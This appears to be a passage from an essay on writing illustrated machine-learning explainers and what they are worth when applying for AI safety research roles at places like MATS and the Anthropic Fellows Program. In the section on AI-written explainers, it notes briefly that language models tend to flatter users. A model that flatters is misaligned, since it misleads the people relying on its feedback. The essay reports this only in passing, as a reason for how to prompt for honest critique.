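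*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) compares diagram tools with human-drawn diagrams, which count as 50 on every measure. The best tool overall scored about 80 for looks, 53 for faithfulness to the paper being illustrated and 30 for conciseness. An AI judge gave the scores, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest the best tools are now about as faithful as people. The low score for conciseness is a bigger problem for explainers, because clutter overloads readers. That tool also produces a flat image, so the author can't edit it piece by piece.

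Another tool in the same paper tended to turn one-way arrows into two-way arrows when it polished a diagram. In a picture of attention, an extra arrowhead would wrongly suggest that the output flows back into the values. Few readers would notice the error, least of all those who most need the explainer.

*PaperBanana* (2026), which presents a tool for drawing method diagrams, defines a faithful diagram as one that may simplify but must keep the main logic and the connections between parts, and must not make anything up. The author of an explainer can use this definition as a checklist by finding support in the source paper or code for every arrow and recalculating every number. If the figure is interactive, the author should also try each control at its extremes and check, for example, that the attention weights still add up to 1.

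AI tools also remove some of the redrawing that taught Alammar how transformers work. An author who gets a polished figure on the first try has fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding. Sketching the figure by hand and then giving the sketch to a model keeps much of what redrawing teaches and still saves most of the drawing time.

### How explainers age

Alammar wrote for the readers of 2018, who usually came to transformers from recurrent networks, older designs that process text one word at a time. The attention calculation was still the same when he began sending beginners to Serrano's article, but for newcomers by then, his comparisons with recurrent networks were just more to learn.

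Parts of the technology have also changed, and most of today's language models use only the decoder half of the original design. An update note on *The Illustrated Transformer* refers readers to a chapter of a book Alammar co-wrote, which covers seven years of changes. These include multi-query attention, in which heads share keys and values to save memory, and RoPE, a newer way of encoding word order. In 2025 Alammar added a link to a free course with animations. The course, which Alammar teaches with Grootendorst, lasts an hour and 44 minutes and includes a lesson on mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network process each word.

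The article has led to a book chapter, a course and a gentler video that Alammar made in 2020. Few people will want to do that much upkeep. Authors can reduce it by choosing a method that is unlikely to change soon and keeping the parts that might change in separate figures. A date and a list of assumed knowledge at the top also help later readers tell whether the article is still meant for them.

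## What an explainer counts for in AI safety hiring

On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic tells applicants who have done interesting independent research, written "a thoughtful blog post" or contributed to open-source software to put that at the top of their resume. About half of its technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning. Anthropic's advice fits what Distill's editors concluded, that flexible institutions take a good article seriously wherever it appears.

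An article may get someone an interview, but they still have to pass it, and Anthropic tests technical applicants with live coding. The advice also applies as much to a post about the applicant's own experiment as to an explainer.

Programmes that train safety researchers ask more directly for research. In a July 2026 listing for its Fellows Program, a four-month research placement, Anthropic (2026) wanted people who can "implement ideas quickly and communicate clearly". For the safety places, it also valued experience with experimental projects and open-source contributions. MATS, which pairs early-career AI safety researchers with mentors, advises applicants to build visible evidence of their skills. It says the strongest applicants care about its mission and have credible references and a record of relevant research or skills.

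Some AI companies also hire people to explain things, but in communication jobs, like Alammar's at Cohere, rather than junior research posts. Anthropic advertised for an *Engineering Editorial Lead* with at least five years of editorial experience to run its engineering blog. The editor plans posts, coaches engineers through their drafts and works with designers on diagrams. An explainer would be a relevant work sample, but a beginner wouldn't have the required experience, and most of the job is improving other people's writing.

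### Neel Nanda's advice to newcomers

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 50 junior researchers. He considers good public work a newcomer's best credential, whether they did it in a prestigious PhD programme or alone. But by public work he mainly means write-ups of the newcomer's own research.

As of September 2025, Nanda advises learners to spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics, programming a small transformer from scratch and practising the main techniques. For the next two to four weeks, they do mini-projects of one to five days, which they should expect to throw away. Then they work in sprints of one or two weeks, and drop a project after each sprint unless it is going very well. He puts the skills with the quickest feedback first. A learner can find out in minutes whether an experiment runs, but may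 need months to find out whether a research idea was any good.

Public write-ups become a priority in the last of these stages. Nanda warns that researchers often leave the writing until the last minute and, after weeks on the project, overestimate how much readers will understand. Someone who has made a good explainer has already practised judging what readers will understand, and can use that skill in research write-ups.

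Public writing also helped Nanda's career. To get past his perfectionism, he wrote one blog post a day for a month, and Wiblin credits those posts with helping to start the field of mechanistic interpretability. Nanda also posts unedited three-hour videos of himself reading and commenting on famous papers, one of which has 30,000 views. He calls this maximising his "luck surface area", meaning that it makes good opportunities more likely to come his way.

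A post in one of these formats takes much less time than a polished explainer. At three hours a post, a month of daily posts takes about 90 hours, slightly less than the 100 hours Distill told authors to expect for one article. That gives the author 30 chances to catch the right person's attention instead of one. A polished article may still find far more readers, but an author looking for a mentor may need to reach only one person.

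AI safety researchers often hire people they already know. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new research team, told the news site Transformer that this is much easier than assessing a stranger. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* criticises the field partly for this habit, which favours people already inside it. A public article is one of the few ways an outsider can become slightly better known to these researchers.

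Nanda's blog was only one of several things in his favour, though. He had also worked at Anthropic and contributed to important research. When 80,000 Hours asked how he had achieved so much by the age of 26, he said "it's mostly luck". He entered mechanistic interpretability when it was tiny, and he noted that people in a fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced members without being exceptionally good. He became team lead because the previous lead stepped down a few months after he arrived. Hundreds of people now work in the field, so a newcomer's posts have more competition.

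### The call for specialist explainers

In 2022 the researcher John Wentworth argued that AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, needed specialists in distillation, or explaining research clearly. He wrote that many alignment researchers were bad or mediocre at explaining their work, and that even the good ones spent a lot of time on it. The mathematics in one of his own posts was so hard to explain that the post came out about two months after he had roughly worked it out, and he still didn't think the explanation was very good.

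Wentworth described two jobs. An independent distiller would choose published research, explain its main argument simply with new examples, and say why it matters. An adjunct distiller would work with one researcher or a small team and regularly write up their thinking. The adjunct could also speed up the research, since a good example can help the people who came up with the idea.

Most of the skills he listed are about understanding. A distiller has to invent examples while reading a mathematical argument, find the intuitive story behind it, and express that story in words or drawings. They also have to bridge most of the gap between researcher and reader, so that neither has to make much effort. Adjuncts need to write quickly without being perfectionists, which is almost the opposite of redrawing every figure six or seven times.

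Wentworth's example of an adjunct was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas for the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano on his way to doing research. Wentworth expected others to follow this path. However, Xu also learned from working directly with experienced researchers. Someone who explains published papers alone gets practice at writing but doesn't get to discuss the ideas with researchers.

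Other alignment researchers doubted that distillation was a separate activity from research. One pointed out that original researchers also read something, get confused and gradually become less confused, but may not write down how. Someone preparing a tutorial may discover that the original result is wrong, and that discovery is research. The same critic had spent a few months writing unoriginal teaching material when he first entered the field, and called it a great way to learn. But he suspected that he had learned more from writing some of his later explanations than anyone would from reading them. If so, an explainer can be worth writing even if no employer sees it.

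Interest in distillation grew after Wentworth's call, although the field may have been ready for it anyway. People ran contests, and MATS made distillation part of its training. Some of the results were excellent, but most of the writers were still learning, so good distillations became harder to find. One member of the community later admitted to flinching at any title containing the word "distillation". Wentworth had asked for people who would specialise in the work, but the contests mostly produced one-off articles.

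There is little sign that paid distillation became an established career. In 2022, at least one person replied to Wentworth offering to pay for it, and another pointed to a similar research support job. But one of the two funders Wentworth suggested, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed later that year along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. MATS offered seven tracks for its autumn 2026 programme, including theory, biosecurity, and founding and field-building, but none for distillation.

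There are also few well-documented cases of people moving from illustrated safety explainers to research jobs. Callum McDougall is well known for teaching interpretability, but the material that Nanda recommends is a set of coding tutorials for a course called ARENA. Learners build and study transformers in the exercises, so writing them takes research programming as well as clear explanation. The tutorials are therefore weak evidence of how much an illustrated article can help a career.

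### What an explainer shows about its author

Nanda describes hiring as an uncertain decision, made with little information about applicants who all want to look like a perfect fit. Managers therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake. The table compares the qualities he thinks interpretability teams want with what an explainer can show.

| Quality | Evidence from an illustrated explainer |
|---|---|
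| Understanding of the main ideas | Strong, if the author can also answer questions about them |
| Productivity and conscientiousness | Fairly good, since the author finished a long project without a boss |
| Engineering | Some from interactive figures, though web code differs from research code |
| Research taste | A little, from the choice of topic |
| Experiment design | None, unless the author ran an experiment |
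| Scepticism about results | A little, if the author tested the paper's claims |

Writing explainers leaves a serious gap in engineering experience. Nanda says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down researchers who otherwise look promising. Researchers at a large company need to find their way around complicated programs that hundreds of colleagues use, and building a self-contained web page is poor practice for that.

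An explainer also gives little evidence of its writer's scepticism, a gap that is easier to overlook. Nanda tells beginners to treat every research result as false until they have tried hard to disprove it, and to be especially suspicious of exciting ones. Someone writing an explainer usually starts with a result that other people have already tested, so they may work very carefully and still never find that a favourite idea of their own is wrong. Nanda thinks well of people who publish careful negative results, because doing so shows they can be honest when their ideas fail.

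### What else 100 hours could buy

A hundred hours is about twelve and a half working days, enough for two of Nanda's five-day mini-projects or twelve of the one-day ones. His 2025 MATS application task, described in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, was to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on an interpretability problem and then submit a write-up with a summary. One explainer takes as long as about eight 12-hour attempts at this task, or five 20-hour ones.

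The comparison is slightly unfair to explainers, because mini-projects are for practice and most leave nothing worth publishing. A more realistic plan for 100 hours might be three two-day projects (48 hours), a one-week sprint on the most promising idea (40 hours) and 12 hours for the write-up. The sprint could easily fail, whereas someone explaining a known method can be fairly sure of having something to show. But even a failed sprint gives the learner practice in planning experiments and interpreting results, which employers want and explainers rarely provide.

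An author can also combine the two by adding a small experiment to an explainer. For example, they could use GPT-2 Small, an old language model small enough for beginners to study, to test the claim that an attention head connects "it" with "animal" in Alammar's sentence about the tired animal. They would quickly run into the problem that GPT-2 can only use earlier words, so at the word "it", the model can't yet use "tired" to determine which noun fits. The original transformer's encoder could use the whole sentence. Someone who only redrew the famous figure might never notice this difference.

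The author could look at the last word instead. They would write 100 pairs of sentences that differ only in that word, so that "tired" points to the animal and "wide" points to the street. For each head, they would count how often the last word gives more weight to the correct noun. A head that always gives more weight to the first noun will be right in exactly 100 of the 200 sentences, so only a score well above 100 is promising. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and one may score well by luck, so the author should test the best head on new sentences.

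Next, the author would switch off that head and check whether the model gets worse at identifying which noun the sentence describes. If nothing changes, the weights show which words the head attends to but not that the model relies on it. The article could then include a new figure, the code, and a few randomly chosen sentences so readers can see more than the best examples. It would still teach attention, but it would also show that the author can design an experiment and has some scepticism.

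People with less programming experience can start with an existing tool. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program released software that draws attribution graphs, which partly reveal the steps a language model took to reach an answer. Nanda suggests using such a graph to form a guess about what the model is doing, then testing that guess by changing the prompt. An author could explain how to read the graphs and include one guess that turned out to be wrong.

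It also matters whether researchers still care about the topic. By September 2025, Nanda was advising newcomers against working on small improvements to sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activity into more understandable parts, although he still recommended using them. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. An explainer of an older technique can still help students, but as a work sample it may suggest that the writer hasn't kept up. Extending a recent paper is safer and gives the writer a good reason to contact the person who did most of the work on it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a sensible idea for extending a paper is one thing that makes him take a stranger's email seriously.

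### When AI can write the explainer

Language models have made explainers easier to write but less convincing as evidence that the writer understands the material. Nanda recommends using the models as tutors, by asking for exercises instead of summaries, or by explaining a paper in one's own words and asking what is wrong. Because models tend to flatter the user, he suggests telling them that a friend wrote the explanation and wants brutally honest feedback. Someone who learns this way may understand the paper better than someone who wrote an explainer without such help in 2018, but a person who has a model write the whole article can publish a page that looks just as good.

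Theoretical computer science has the same problem with research papers. AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding them, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, one of the field's main conferences. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The organisers worried that some speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers.

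They therefore required a video with every submission, making clear explanation part of how STOC judges original research. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear on screen and explain the main ideas, usually for 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers ignore production quality but may reject a paper for a poor explanation, whatever its technical merits.

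An author can rehearse a script that a model wrote, so a video doesn't prove that its author understands the material. Unseen questions are harder to prepare for, so someone who wants an explainer to count as evidence could reply to readers' questions in public, or add a short, unedited recording of themselves working through a new example. Nanda's three-hour paper readings already offer this kind of evidence, because viewers can watch him get stuck.

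Write-ups have also become less convincing, since AI can write the code and run the experiments. Employers can respond by testing people directly, as Anthropic does with live coding. MATS bans applicants from using language models to write any part of the application unless a particular test allows it. Public work of either kind can still attract attention, but applicants should expect to defend it in person.

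### How hard it is to get into MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program

According to MATS's analysis of its selection data (2026), about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. About 600 reached the stage where they applied to particular mentors, and about 120, or 5.5% of all applicants, received offers. In summer 2022, the first round with open applications, MATS accepted a third of applicants.

For the 2026 applicants who wanted to run experiments, MATS used language models to grade their materials and combined the grades into one score. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives the formula:

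score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical grade and 17.5% of the total, more than all the soft skills together. An explainer would probably help most with soft skills, and an interactive one might also help with software engineering, which made up 10.5% of the total. A point for research skills was worth 3.3 times as much as a point for soft skills. MATS reduced the research grade by up to 40% if the research had little to do with the mentors' projects, but even after the full reduction, a point for research was worth twice as much as a point for soft skills.

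These scores don't predict very well who will succeed at MATS. In three earlier rounds, application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. A publication record was the most consistent sign of success, which again favours research over explainers. The comparison included fewer than 70 people in each round. MATS had also already rejected the weakest applicants, which makes any measure look less useful than it is. Explainers weren't analysed separately.

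MATS also tests applicants directly. Applicants to the experimental track of the programme starting in January 2027 had to take one or two tests of research taste and technical skill before mentors reviewed their applications. The coding test takes three to five hours. MATS encourages people to reapply, and says it regularly accepts applicants who have failed several times. Rejected applicants can use the months before the next round to finish a project.

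People who get into AI safety research programmes have good prospects. MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. More than 200 people have joined the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025. According to Anthropic, over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and over 35% of those in past rounds went on to work full-time at the company. In its July 2026 listing, Anthropic said that 25% to 50% of fellows received a full-time offer, depending on the round. These percentages cover only people the programmes accepted, many of whom might have found safety jobs anyway.
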